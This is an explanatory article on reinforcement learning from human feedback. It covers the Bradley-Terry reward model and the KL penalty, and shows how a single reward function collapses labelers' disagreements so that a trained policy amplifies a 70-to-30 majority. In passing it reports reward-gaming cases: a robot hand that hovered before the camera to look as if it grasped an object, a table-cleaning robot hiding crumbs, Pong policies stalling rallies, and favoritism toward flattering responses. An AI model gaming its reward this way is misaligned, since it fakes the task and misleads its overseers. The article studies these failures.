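# Reinforcement learning from human feedback and preferences that differ between people

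## Why learn the objective from people's judgments

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. People compare pairs of outputs and record which one is better, a neural network learns to predict those choices by giving each output a numerical score, and the system then trains to produce outputs that score highly. Researchers first used the modern form of the method to train simulated robots and programs that play video games. It is now a standard step in turning a language model, which by itself only continues text, into a chatbot that answers people.

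Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. The agent is the system that acts, which here is the chatbot. It acts by writing a response to a prompt, the message a user has typed. The policy is the rule by which the agent acts. For a chatbot, the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible response. The reward is a number that grades a response, and training shifts probability toward responses with higher rewards. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but conversation has no score, so developers collect labels instead. A label is one person's recorded judgment, usually of which of two responses to the same prompt is better, and the person who gives it is a labeler. The reward model is the network that learns from these labels. It takes in a prompt and a response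 and outputs a single number. It is usually fitted on the assumption, called the Bradley-Terry model, that the larger the gap between two responses' numbers, the more predictable the choice between them.

All this machinery is a way around two problems, and it copes with them very unequally.

### A goal nobody can write down

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a robot that has to clean a table. The robot's reward has to be a formula based on its sensor readings. If the formula gives full marks whenever the camera detects no crumbs, the robot can earn them by wiping the table, but also by dropping a cloth over the crumbs or pointing the camera at the wall. A designer can patch those two cases but will then meet another, because the formula only approximates what the designer wants, and training favors whatever scores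 highest. It is even harder to write a formula for a chatbot that should reply kindly to a grieving user. If the formula counts sympathetic words, the chatbot will learn to fill its replies with them.

People can, however, recognize good behavior that they could neither define nor perform. Christiano and colleagues used about an hour of human feedback to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behavior for which it is unclear how to write a reward. The person watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and picked the better one. Having a person grade everything would have been impractical, since this kind of training can involve thousands of hours of experience. Instead, these choices were used to train a reward model that graded the agent's behavior, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of its interactions. Anything the reward model fails to learn from the choices therefore never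 reaches the policy by this route.

Researchers had learned objectives from people's judgments before Christiano and colleagues did so in 2017. Knox and Stone's TAMER system learned a reward from a human trainer, in tasks simple enough to master quickly. In 2011, Pilarski and colleagues trained agents on live human feedback, but the agents learned only in sessions where the trainer was giving it. A year later, Wilson and colleagues used comparisons between stretches of behavior, but a simulated person made the comparisons. Akrour and colleagues came closest in 2012 and 2014, when they fitted a reward to human comparisons and then optimized it, in small worlds and with hand-coded features. By their own account, Christiano and colleagues followed the same basic approach, and they added scale. Language researchers had separately been learning from feedback since before today's large models.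 In *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) surveyed 95 papers on the subject and found it still unclear how to collect and use feedback well where preferences and values are highly subjective.

### A goal people may not share

The backflip example works because people more or less agree on what a backflip is. They agree less on how to respond to a user who types "I'm struggling with a loss", an example from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025). Some people would want a response that draws on their faith, while others would want a secular one, such as that healing takes time. Either response could be right, depending on the person, so a cleverer formula for the objective would not help.

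The prompt is invented, but people do differ in this way. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026), a benchmark of chatbot answers to everyday ethical questions, reports that respondents who were more religious generally expected more references to religion. Non-religious respondents still rated religious perspectives as moderately relevant, which suggests that the two groups differ more in degree than in kind.

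Labels directly address the problem of a goal nobody can write down, because people can pick the better condolence without defining a good one. When people don't share a goal, labels can provide evidence of the disagreement but don't resolve it. Suppose ten labelers compare the secular and religious responses, and six pick the secular one. The reward model must give each response one number. If the secular response gets the higher number, training pushes the chatbot toward it for every user who types that prompt, including users like the other four labelers. If the numbers tie, training favors neither response, and the chatbot keeps whatever habit it had before. Either way, it doesn't learn to find out whom it is talking to. It could learn to do so if labelers also saw a response that asks about the user's beliefs, and liked it, but they can choose only among the responses they are shown.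 Zhang and colleagues stress that the same limit applies to the original pair, since the data won't show the disagreement at all if the model that writes the candidates hardly ever writes a religious one.

The trouble is partly historical, because the 2017 method describes one human overseer, whose preferences a single reward function is supposed to explain. Developers later pooled labels from many people but kept the single reward function. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey that applies the mathematics of voting to AI training, describes the resulting assumption that labelers are interchangeable and their disagreements are noisy observations of one underlying truth.

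How much damage this does depends on the subject. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) accept that people may share an intuition about goals such as safety, but object to assuming one where ideas of right behavior vary with background and belief. People may not share an intuition even about safety. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected disputed comparisons, including one in which the prompt asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. Labelers disagreed over whether a response that rejected the premise was better than one that supplied a list.

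The alternatives to labels handle differing preferences no better, and some are worse at conveying a task that is hard to specify. A hand-written reward fails in the table example, and whoever wrote it would decide how the chatbot answers the grieving user. In imitation learning, people demonstrate the task and the model copies them or infers a reward from what they did. This requires someone who can give the demonstration, which is difficult for a robot with many joints and a body nothing like a human one. Demonstrations for a chatbot are easy enough to get, and developers commonly begin by training on responses that people have written. Imitation also preserves some variety, since a model that faithfully copies a mix of religious and secular condolences will keep producing some of each, though without regard to who is asking.

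Developers can also write principles in plain language and have a model criticize and revise its own responses against them, as Anthropic did in Constitutional AI. Such principles can capture a good deal that a sensor formula cannot. But "be compassionate" does not settle which of the two condolences is better. Halpern and colleagues also point out in a 2026 survey that a constitution is itself made by combining people's principles, and that someone must still use discretion where those principles conflict.

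### Three readings of a disagreement

What a method ought to do with two opposite labels depends on why they are opposite.

One labeler may have made an error, such as misreading a response, missing a false statement or clicking the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this in their reward model by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, reasoning that people make mistakes at a roughly constant rate however obvious the comparison is. If such errors are the only problem, collecting more labels will fix it, provided the errors do not all lean the same way. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) adds that some labels may not reflect any opinion. It cites a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, in which people who answered the same political questions at different times often gave close to random answers. Labelers who are required to choose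 will produce a label even when they have no preference.

Labelers may also disagree because they are missing context, and would agree if they had the same situation or question in mind. Ghafouri and colleagues use the word "helpful" as an example. One labeler takes it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another actionable, and each applies their own meaning quite consistently. Collecting more labels will not fix this, though asking a clearer question might. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, offer a hypothetical with higher stakes. A college-admissions chatbot learns from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which is a small gain for most users and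 a serious loss for the students who need the money. Presumably none of the customers think poor students shouldn't be told about the grant, but the reward model was never given the users' incomes, which explain the labels.

Siththaranjan and colleagues call such a fact hidden context, which they define as any information that affects the labels but does not reach the reward model. Their term is broader than the reading just described because it also covers who the labeler is and random variation in one person's judgment. They therefore represent a mistake, an unstated income and a religious conviction in the same mathematical form. This is convenient for proofs, but the three require different remedies.

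The remaining disagreements come from differences in values, which persist even when everybody has read carefully and knows all the relevant facts. More data won't resolve them, so somebody has to decide whether the chatbot follows the larger group, looks for a compromise or treats users differently. The grieving user is a milder case, because believers and non-believers could well agree that each mourner should get the response that suits them. The chatbot would then need to know whether the user is a believer, and it could ask. The pet owner's question is harder, because the labelers may disagree about what a chatbot should tell anyone, and giving each user the answer they prefer would amount to taking one side.

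A vote count alone does not distinguish indecision from a clash of values. A six-to-four split can come from ten people who all lean slightly toward the secular response but waver, or from six firm secularists and four firm believers. A developer who treats the second group's split as error ignores four people's convictions, while one who treats the first group's split as a clash of values will build a complex system to represent indecision. The two can also mix within one person. Ghafouri and colleagues describe preferences that people construct on the spot from whatever considerations are salient, so a labeler who picks one response in 75% of contexts has a weak preference rather than a mistaken one.

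### Choices as a stand-in for values

A more basic objection is that labels record the wrong kind of thing. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) raises it against any approach that treats human preferences as the target for an AI system. A preference, in the mathematical sense, is only an ordering of two options and doesn't include the reasons for it. One labeler might pick the secular condolence because it is shorter, and another because religious comfort from a machine seems offensive. Their labels are identical, but they could disagree on the next prompt. On this view, people construct their preferences out of values and reasons, so a system that learns only the orderings has little basis for extending them to new cases.

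People also don't always have a ranking to give. Tan and colleagues describe someone choosing between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. That person may rank neither option above the other and still not consider them equal, which a single number per option cannot represent. In the 2017 experiments, people could mark two clips as impossible to compare, and the method then left that comparison out of its data.

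Their last worry is that if most labelers are insensitive to some form of discrimination, such as an antisemitic trope, a system trained on the pooled labels will almost certainly cause harm, however accurately it has learned the labelers' choices.

The same paper gives the best reply, which is that labels can be evidence about what is good rather than its definition. Labelers in RLHF mostly judge responses against a standard, such as helpfulness or truthfulness, rather than report what they personally want. That standard is the target, and a machine can learn an approximation of it from the labels. On this reading, a bad response is still bad even if most labelers prefer it, and a developer may give more weight to people whom a harm would directly affect, since they often know more about it.

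This seems right, and it answers the objection that the method defines goodness by majority vote. But if labels are evidence, there must be something they are evidence of. With the backflip, that is a single shared idea. For contested prompts, Tan and colleagues propose the ideal of a good assistant, who does not presume to know a person's values and respects the ones that person has. They want the people affected to negotiate the details. People may well find this ideal easier to agree on than the wording of a condolence. It is unclear whether ordinary labels can teach it, because the complaint about missing reasons still applies, and a record of choices alone is thin evidence about why people made them.

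### Kinds of evidence

Whether RLHF handles disagreement sensibly is partly a mathematical question and partly an empirical one. Proofs can establish what a method must do, or could do at worst, when its assumptions hold. For instance, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, treat a single reward fitted to many people as the utility of a "mythical" user and analyze how badly serving that user can serve the real ones. Such a proof does not establish how often the bad cases occur. Labeling records contain real disagreements over real responses, though usually with little about the reasons, and hired labelers are not the public. Representative surveys come closer to the public and can measure how far people differ over the responses researchers chose to show them, but not how training would handle those differences. Training experiments do test that, often with simulated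 labelers whose disagreements the researchers wrote themselves, which makes success easy to check and somewhat easier to achieve. Released models are the only evidence of what users actually get, but they are also the hardest to interpret. The data, labels, written rules and training all shape the result, and an outsider can rarely tell which of them removed a disagreement.

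## How comparisons become a reward function

### Why labelers compare

Comparisons avoid a problem with scores, which would be the simplest judgments to collect. A labeler could give the secular condolence 6 out of 7 and the religious one 4, and a network could learn to predict those numbers. But one labeler gives a 6 to anything competent, while another saves it for the best response of the week. A strict labeler and a lenient one can still pick the same winner when they compare two responses. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons mainly because they found that people gave them much more consistently than scores. OpenAI's researchers also relied on this consistency in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Contractors scored four critiques of one problem side by side, and the researchers looked at which critique scored higher rather than at how high it scored.

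Putting two responses side by side also seems to change what people notice. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), labelers rated responses from 1 to 7, sometimes one at a time and sometimes in pairs. The researchers turned both sets of ratings into preferences and found that they conflicted on 58% of 500 comparisons. Two coin flips would conflict only half the time, so ties presumably count as conflicts. The researchers explain the disagreement by saying that people attend to different qualities in the two settings. If so, comparisons and scores capture somewhat different judgments, and a developer's choice of format affects the result.

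A comparison doesn't record how strongly a labeler prefers one response. A labeler who finds the secular condolence slightly better and a labeler who is appalled by the religious one will give the same label. Some interfaces ask how strong the preference is. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a five-point scale running from "A much better" to "B much better", and an eight-point scale with no middle option, which rules out ties. Developers then usually discard the strength and keep only which response the labeler preferred. Meta used the strength for Llama 2, requiring a larger gap in reward where labelers had reported a larger difference, but stopped doing so for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements. Keeping the strength would not fully solve the problem, because "much better" can mean different things to different labelers, just as a 6 can.

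Labelers can also rank several responses at once. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how labelers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. The researchers then split each ranking into pairs, which gave six pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. This produces many comparisons for little extra work, but the pairs from one ranking are not independent. When the researchers shuffled them into the data as if they were, the network overfitted, learning quirks of the training examples that did not carry over to new ones. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together fixed this.

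The Plackett-Luce model instead treats the whole ranking as a series of choices, first of the best response, then of the best of the rest, and so on. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proved that, for a simple class of rewards, both approaches converge on the right answer, but splitting rankings into pairs uses the data less efficiently. Chatbot users mostly see thumbs up and down buttons for a single response, which involve no comparison.

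### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from choices to numbers, a developer needs an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here P(A over B) is the chance that a labeler picks response A over response B, r(A) and r(B) are the two rewards, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a 50% chance of picking A. The chance rises to 73% if r(A) is higher by 1, and to 95% if it is higher by 3. Chess ratings work the same way in different units, with a lead of 400 Elo points predicting ten wins for every loss.

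The formula follows from a small story about how a person chooses. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) tells it one labeler at a time. Labeler i has some fixed value for each response, u_i(A) and u_i(B). On reading a response, the labeler forms an impression of it, which is that value plus a random error, and then picks the response with the higher impression. So labeler i picks A whenever

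u_i(A) + ε_A > u_i(B) + ε_B, or equivalently ε_B − ε_A < u_i(A) − u_i(B)

where ε_A and ε_B are the two errors. Now suppose that the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. The difference between two such errors follows a logistic distribution, and the chance that it falls below the gap in values is

P(i picks A) = σ(η · (u_i(A) − u_i(B)))

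The number η is the choice sharpness. When the errors are small, η is large and the labeler reliably picks the response they value more.

Gumbel errors are one possible assumption. Normally distributed errors give a different formula, the Thurstone-Mosteller model (*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, 2025). The advantage of Gumbel errors is that they give a simple closed-form formula.

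The choice sharpness, η, matters more. A standard reward model has no separate parameter for η, so the gap in learned reward equals the gap in value multiplied by η. A small difference in value that labelers judge carefully can therefore produce the same reward gap as a large difference that they judge carelessly.

### Fitting the numbers

Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. For each label, it computes a penalty called the cross-entropy loss:

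loss = −ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

In this formula x is the prompt, y_w is the response the labeler chose (w for "win"), y_l is the one they rejected (l for "lose"), and r is the reward model. The σ term is the probability the model gave to the labeler's choice, and ln is the natural logarithm. The loss is 0.13 if the chosen response's reward is 2 higher than the rejected one's, and 2.13 if it is 2 lower. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss over all the labels. When a labeler calls two responses equally good, Christiano and colleagues count the label as half a win for each.

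Suppose 100 labelers compare A with B and 70 prefer A. Only the gap between the two rewards matters, so call it d. The average loss is

L(d) = −0.7 ln σ(d) − 0.3 ln σ(−d)

The slope of this curve is σ(d) − 0.7, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) = 0.7, which gives d = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The average loss is 0.61 at that gap, 0.69 with no gap, and 0.73 with a gap of 2. Exaggerating the majority's preference to a gap of 2 therefore fits the labels worse than ignoring it.

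The 30 dissenters hold the gap at 0.85, whereas 100 identical labels would keep pushing it upward with no natural stopping point. (Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large rewards to their analysis because the loss may otherwise have no minimum.) But the dissenters have this effect only if the developer keeps all the labels. Halpern and colleagues report in their 2026 survey that many prominent developers take a majority vote first. After the vote, a 70 to 30 split looks the same as a unanimous one. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) avoids this by training on the split itself, using four public datasets that have several labels for each comparison.

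The fit determines the gap but not the rewards themselves. A could get 0.85 and B 0, or A could get 1,000.85 and B 1,000, because any constant c cancels:

(r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c) = r(A) − r(B)

Labelers only compare responses to the same prompt, so the constant can even differ from one prompt to the next. A reward of 5 therefore means nothing in isolation. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by convention, shifting all rewards so that responses written by their labelers averaged 0. (Doubling every reward, by contrast, does change the predictions: a gap of 1.7 would mean that 84% prefer A.)

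The missing constant also hides differences between people. A mourner who finds both condolences tasteless and one who would welcome either can give identical labels, as long as they prefer the same one.

### Responses nobody labeled

In chess, a rating system can keep one number per player because relatively few players each play many games. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that RLHF lacks this advantage. Its "players" are prompt-response pairs. There are about as many pairs as comparisons, and many responses appear in only a handful of comparisons. During training, the policy will also generate responses that no labeler has seen, and these need rewards.

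The remedy is to predict a response's reward from its features. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) traces this approach in statistics to 1973, when Springall treated a player's ability as a weighted sum of measured characteristics. A reward model also uses a weighted sum, but of features that a neural network has learned. Ouyang and colleagues started from a language model they had already trained on human-written responses. They removed the final layer, which produces words, and had the network output a single number instead.

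The same network processes every prompt and response, so a label affects more than the pair it came from. If 70 of 100 labelers prefer the secular condolence, training will also tend to raise the rewards of secular replies to someone whose parent is ill or whose marriage has ended, even though nobody compared replies to those prompts. This lets a few thousand labels guide a chatbot on millions of prompts, but it also means that a disagreement over one prompt can affect rewards on others. The network's predicted rewards are less reliable for prompts and responses that are less like the labeled ones. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that rewards are meaningfully comparable only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect.

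According to Halpern and colleagues, a reward model has to generalize to new responses, to new prompts and to people who gave no labels. The network receives the text of a new response or prompt as input, but no information about a new person.

Developers check a reward model by holding back some labels and counting how often the model gives the higher reward to the response the labeler chose. Ouyang and colleagues also checked accuracy on new labelers by dividing their labelers into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the labelers left out and 72.4% on the labelers whose data was used in training.

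Whether 72.4% accuracy is good depends on how often labelers agreed with one another, which was 72.6% of the time. A model's accuracy can be higher than that agreement rate. If labelers split 70 to 30 in favor of A, a model that always picks A is right 70% of the time, because every dissenting label counts as an error, while two randomly chosen labelers agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). By the same arithmetic, an agreement rate of 72.6% means the highest possible accuracy is between 73% and 84%. It is 73% if labelers are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the others, and 84% if they split 84 to 16 on every pair. The model was therefore somewhere between about as accurate as a single reward can be and more than ten points short of that, and these two figures don't show where in that range it was.

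The small drop for unfamiliar labelers suggests that, within this team, it did not matter much whose labels the model was trained on. But the team was about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test, and nearly half of the prompts asked for a piece of writing. A sharp disagreement confined to prompts about religion would hardly change the average.

### Where the labeler disappears

The derivation of the Bradley-Terry formula used separate values, u_i, for each labeler, but the loss uses a single r for all of them. Before training, the developer pools everyone's labels into records that contain only a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, so the labeler's identity becomes hidden context. Modeling choices as the result of impressions with errors is reasonable for one person. Applied to the pooled records, that model treats 70 labels for A and 30 for B as the work of one judge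 who slightly prefers A and misjudges the pair 30% of the time.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out when comparison data fit the assumption of a single judge. The data contain only the probability, for each prompt and pair of responses, that one response beats the other. A single set of rewards can reproduce those probabilities only if the odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, then A has to beat C about 84% of the time. Real labelers might well prefer A to C only 60% of the time, and then no three rewards will fit. Training instead finds the nearest set of probabilities that rewards can produce, and under idealized conditions the resulting rewards rank responses by their average share of wins against the other candidates, known as the Borda score. With only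 two responses, some difference in reward fits any split, so a developer who sees 70 to 30 on a single pair can't tell from the fit whether the single-judge assumption is wrong.

Recording who made each judgment would show whether labelers disagree with one another or are individually inconsistent. Suppose ten labelers each judge the same pair ten times, and A wins 70 of the 100 judgments. Either every labeler picked A seven times, or seven labelers always picked A and three never did. Without the labelers' names, the two records are identical, and both give a reward gap of 0.85 between A and B. Treating all the judgments as coming from one inconsistent judge is accurate only in the first case.

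Recording who made each comparison is useful, however, only if the same people make more than one. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study what repeated judgments by the same person can reveal, and note that such judgments are scarce. An early 2024 dataset from Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, and rarely on the same question. The paper's analysis also assumes that a person's repeated judgments are independent, but a labeler who sees the same two condolences again an hour later will probably remember their first answer.

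Most public datasets do not keep even this much. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) reports that the major ones have either a single labeler per item or one merged label. One of them, HelpSteer2, at first included only the average of five labelers' scores, and the individual scores were released later. MultiPref, another public dataset, goes further and includes an identifier for each of the 227 labelers in its training data.

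Even then, the result depends on how the developer uses the labelers' identifiers. *RE-PO* (2025) uses MultiPref's identifiers to estimate how reliable each labeler is. Models trained with those estimates scored higher on a standard chatbot benchmark (41.1 against 36.7 for one of them). This is a sensible way to deal with careless labelers, but a religious labeler who consistently prefers religious condolences, on a team of mostly secular colleagues, could look just like a careless one and lose influence. The identifiers would then have made the single reward function more confident. Other researchers have used identifiers to fit a separate reward function to each person.

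### When one judge is enough

The assumption does no harm on many tasks. If everyone wants the same backflip and the labelers only occasionally make mistakes, a 70 to 30 split means that the two clips were close in quality, so their rewards should differ only slightly. Halpern and colleagues observe that the standard method has done well on tasks where people largely agree.

Labelers who would all rank the responses in the same order may differ in how much they care about the differences or how carefully they choose. With enough labels spread evenly over the pairs, the pooled rewards will still come out in that order, although the sizes of the gaps may not match how strongly any labeler feels about the differences.

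Some differences between people stop mattering when the prompt reveals them. If the grieving user writes that the funeral mass is on Friday, believers and non-believers can both judge which response suits a Catholic, and the network can use the same clue.

Labelers can agree with one another and still prefer worse responses, though. Lambert lists several habits they tend to share, such as favoring longer responses and ones that flatter the user. Labels shaped by these habits may fit the assumption of a single judge well, but collecting more of the same kind will not correct the shared bias.

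A developer can rarely decide task by task whether to treat disagreement between labelers as error or as a real difference in preference. The loss treats dissenting labels the same way whatever the task, but the same dataset will contain requests to fix a spreadsheet formula, where a dissenting label is probably a mistake, and messages from grieving people, where it may well be sincere.

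## How the learned reward trains a model

A reward model only scores condolences, so developers use its scores to train the policy, the model that writes them. This second stage can change a disagreement far more than the first. Fitting the reward turned a 70 to 30 split into a gap of 0.85 between two scores, and what the chatbot ends up writing depends on how strongly training then favors the higher score.

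### The 2017 loop

In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, three processes ran at the same time:

1. The policy acted in the simulator, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to collect more predicted reward.
2. The software cut pairs of short clips from the policy's behavior and sent them to a person to compare.
3. The software refitted the reward model to the comparisons collected so far.

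The three processes ran asynchronously. The person labeled clips of the policy's behavior, the reward model learned from those labels, and the policy trained on the updated rewards. This changed the policy's behavior, which produced new clips for the person to label.

A label covers a whole clip, but the policy needs a reward at every moment. The reward model therefore predicts a reward for each moment. These rewards are added up over each clip, and the totals for the two clips being compared go into the Bradley-Terry formula. People don't have to mark which part of a clip was good. If they keep preferring clips that contain a certain movement, the predicted reward for that movement rises.

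The reward was the average of three networks, each fitted to a different random resample of the labels. The software also used these networks to choose which pairs to show the person. It drew ten times as many candidate pairs as the person would see, had each network predict how likely the person was to prefer each option, and showed the pairs on which the predictions differed most. This rule measures disagreement between networks, so it can miss pairs on which people disagree. If labelers split evenly on a pair, all three networks may correctly predict 50%, and the software is then unlikely to choose that pair again. Christiano and colleagues call their selection rule crude, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

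The assumed 10% of random answers changes the Bradley-Terry formula to

P(A over B) = 0.9 · σ(r(A) − r(B)) + 0.05

so the predicted chance never goes above 95% or below 5%. This limits the influence of a single odd label. If A's reward is 10 higher than B's and someone picks B, the ordinary loss is about 10, but with this change it is about 3. That makes sense for a slip of the finger. A labeler who firmly prefers B gets the same treatment.

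### Results on robots and games

The first tests used tasks that already had a score, which the researchers hid from the policy. On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 human labels per task nearly matched training on the true score. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 human labels each, results varied. Human labels worked better than the true score on the driving game Enduro, because people rewarded any progress toward passing a car, while the game gives points only for passing one. On Qbert the policy never beat the first level. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback*, a blog post about the same work, also lists Breakout as an outright failure, though the paper reports substantial improvement there with simulated labels. Contractors typically took three to five seconds to judge a pair, so labeling took between 30 minutes and five hours per task.

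The backflip took about 900 labels, while the policy practiced for about 70 hours of simulated time, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, but the resulting flip was less elegant.

Disagreement between labelers appears in these experiments only as lost efficiency. Christiano and colleagues compared human labels with those from a program that always picked the clip with the higher true score. On the Atari games, training with human labels often worked about as well as training with 40% fewer of the program's labels. They suggest several possible reasons, including human error, labels that arrived at uneven rates, and inconsistent judgments among contractors on the same run.

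The instructions left little else to disagree about. For a one-legged robot, contractors had to favor movement to the right and use height only to break ties. For Pong, they had to reward knocking the ball past the opponent. For the backflip, the researchers supplied the labels themselves. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about goals that people disagree on.

One test showed why people need to keep providing labels throughout training. The researchers collected all the labels at the start, so the reward model was trained only on the policy's clumsy early play and captured only part of the true reward. On Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced extremely long, repetitive rallies. A person watching clips of those rallies could have rated them poorly, but labeling had already ended.

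Continued labeling doesn't help when the labeler can't see the fault. OpenAI describes a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

### The language-model version

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. Two years later, Ouyang and colleagues used much the same steps for InstructGPT.

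Researchers first trained InstructGPT to imitate responses written by people, using about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model was the starting point for the policy, and a frozen copy of it served as the reference model. By contrast, a robot trained in 2017 started with random movements. Next, labelers compared responses, and the researchers fitted a reward model to their choices, using about 33,000 prompts. In the last step, which used no human labels, the policy generated responses to about 31,000 further prompts and the reward model scored them.

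Developers train the policy with a policy-gradient method because they can't directly calculate which small change to the network would improve the grade when a response is a string of separate words drawn at random from the policy's probabilities. The policy writes a response, the reward model grades the finished text, and another network, the value function, predicts the grade. The update then makes the response's words more likely if the grade is higher than predicted and less likely if it is lower. Both studies used a version of this method called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which also limits how much each update changes the policy.

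Later systems repeat the loop of labeling and retraining less often than the 2017 system did. Stiennon and colleagues alternated between sending large batches of comparisons to labelers and retraining. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their comparisons from models that had received only supervised training, though they could in principle have kept collecting labels on each new policy. This brings back the danger seen in Pong, that the policy moves to behavior no label covers. The main protection is to limit how far the policy moves from its starting point.

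### The KL penalty

The protection is a charge for moving away from the reference model. In full, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses y to prompts x. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, π_ref. It is the average of ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's responses, and it is zero if the two models' probabilities are the same. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. A response that is ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference model incurs a penalty of 2.3β, since ln 10 is about 2.3.

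Stiennon and colleagues penalize the policy for diverging from the original model, both to keep its responses similar to the ones the reward model was trained on and to discourage it from producing only one kind of answer.

The best possible policy has an exact formula, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take over from earlier work:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

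Each response's reference probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward. Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1.

To see why this is the best policy, solve the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · ln(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · ln Z(x)

Put this into the objective, and for each prompt it simplifies to

β · ln Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

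The first term doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies are identical, so the objective is highest when π = π*.

(Some papers, including the 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues, write β for the inverse of this quantity. A larger β then means a weaker pull toward the reference model.)

### What happens to a 70 to 30 split

Take the two condolences again, with 70 of 100 labelers preferring A and a reward gap of ln(70/30). Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write either one and writes nothing else. The formula then gives

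odds of A over B = (70/30)^(1/β)

At β = 1, the policy writes A 70% of the time, the same share as among the labelers. At β = 0.25, the odds of A are raised to the fourth power, and the policy writes A about 97% of the time. At β = 0.1, they are raised to the tenth power, and the share is about 99.98%. The reward model is the same in all three cases and predicts the labelers' 70/30 split exactly.

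The main summarization runs used β = 0.05 and InstructGPT used β = 0.02, so these are not extreme settings. The table also gives the share of A for closer votes.

| β | 51 to 49 | 60 to 40 | 70 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 60% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 54% | 84% | 97% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 98% | 99.98% |
| 0.05 | 69% | 99.97% | over 99.99% |
| 0.02 | 88% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

These figures describe the policy that training aims for. Real runs stop after a fixed amount of training and may not reach it, and a real reward model will not reproduce the split exactly, but the direction of the effect is still clear. Halpern and colleagues point out more generally that a strong push can shift a lot of probability because of a small gap, so minor errors in the reward can have large effects on the policy. The table shows that such a shift can happen even when the reward contains no errors.

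When the policy writes condolences A and B equally often, the expected grade is halfway between their grades. A's grade is above it and B's is below, so each PPO update makes A more common. The expected grade then rises toward A's, leaving B's even further below it. The 30 dissenters affect this only through the size of the gap between the two grades, and only the KL penalty limits the shift toward A.

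The best policy also depends on the reference model. If the reference model wrote A only 20% of the time, the best policy at β = 1 would write A 37% of the time, which matches neither the labelers nor the reference model. At β = 0.1 it would still write A 99.9% of the time. With a very large β, the policy stays close to the reference model. At β = 1, the policy reproduces the labelers' split only if the reference model writes A and B equally often.

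The penalty meant to prevent collapse does little to protect a minority response, because dropping that response adds little to the KL divergence. Going from an even mix of A and B to A every time produces a divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69. For comparison, Stiennon and colleagues trained one policy, which performed badly, to a divergence of 250. These are averages over many prompts and whole responses, so the comparison is rough. But a limit loose enough to let a policy learn to write better summaries will usually also let it drop a minority answer.

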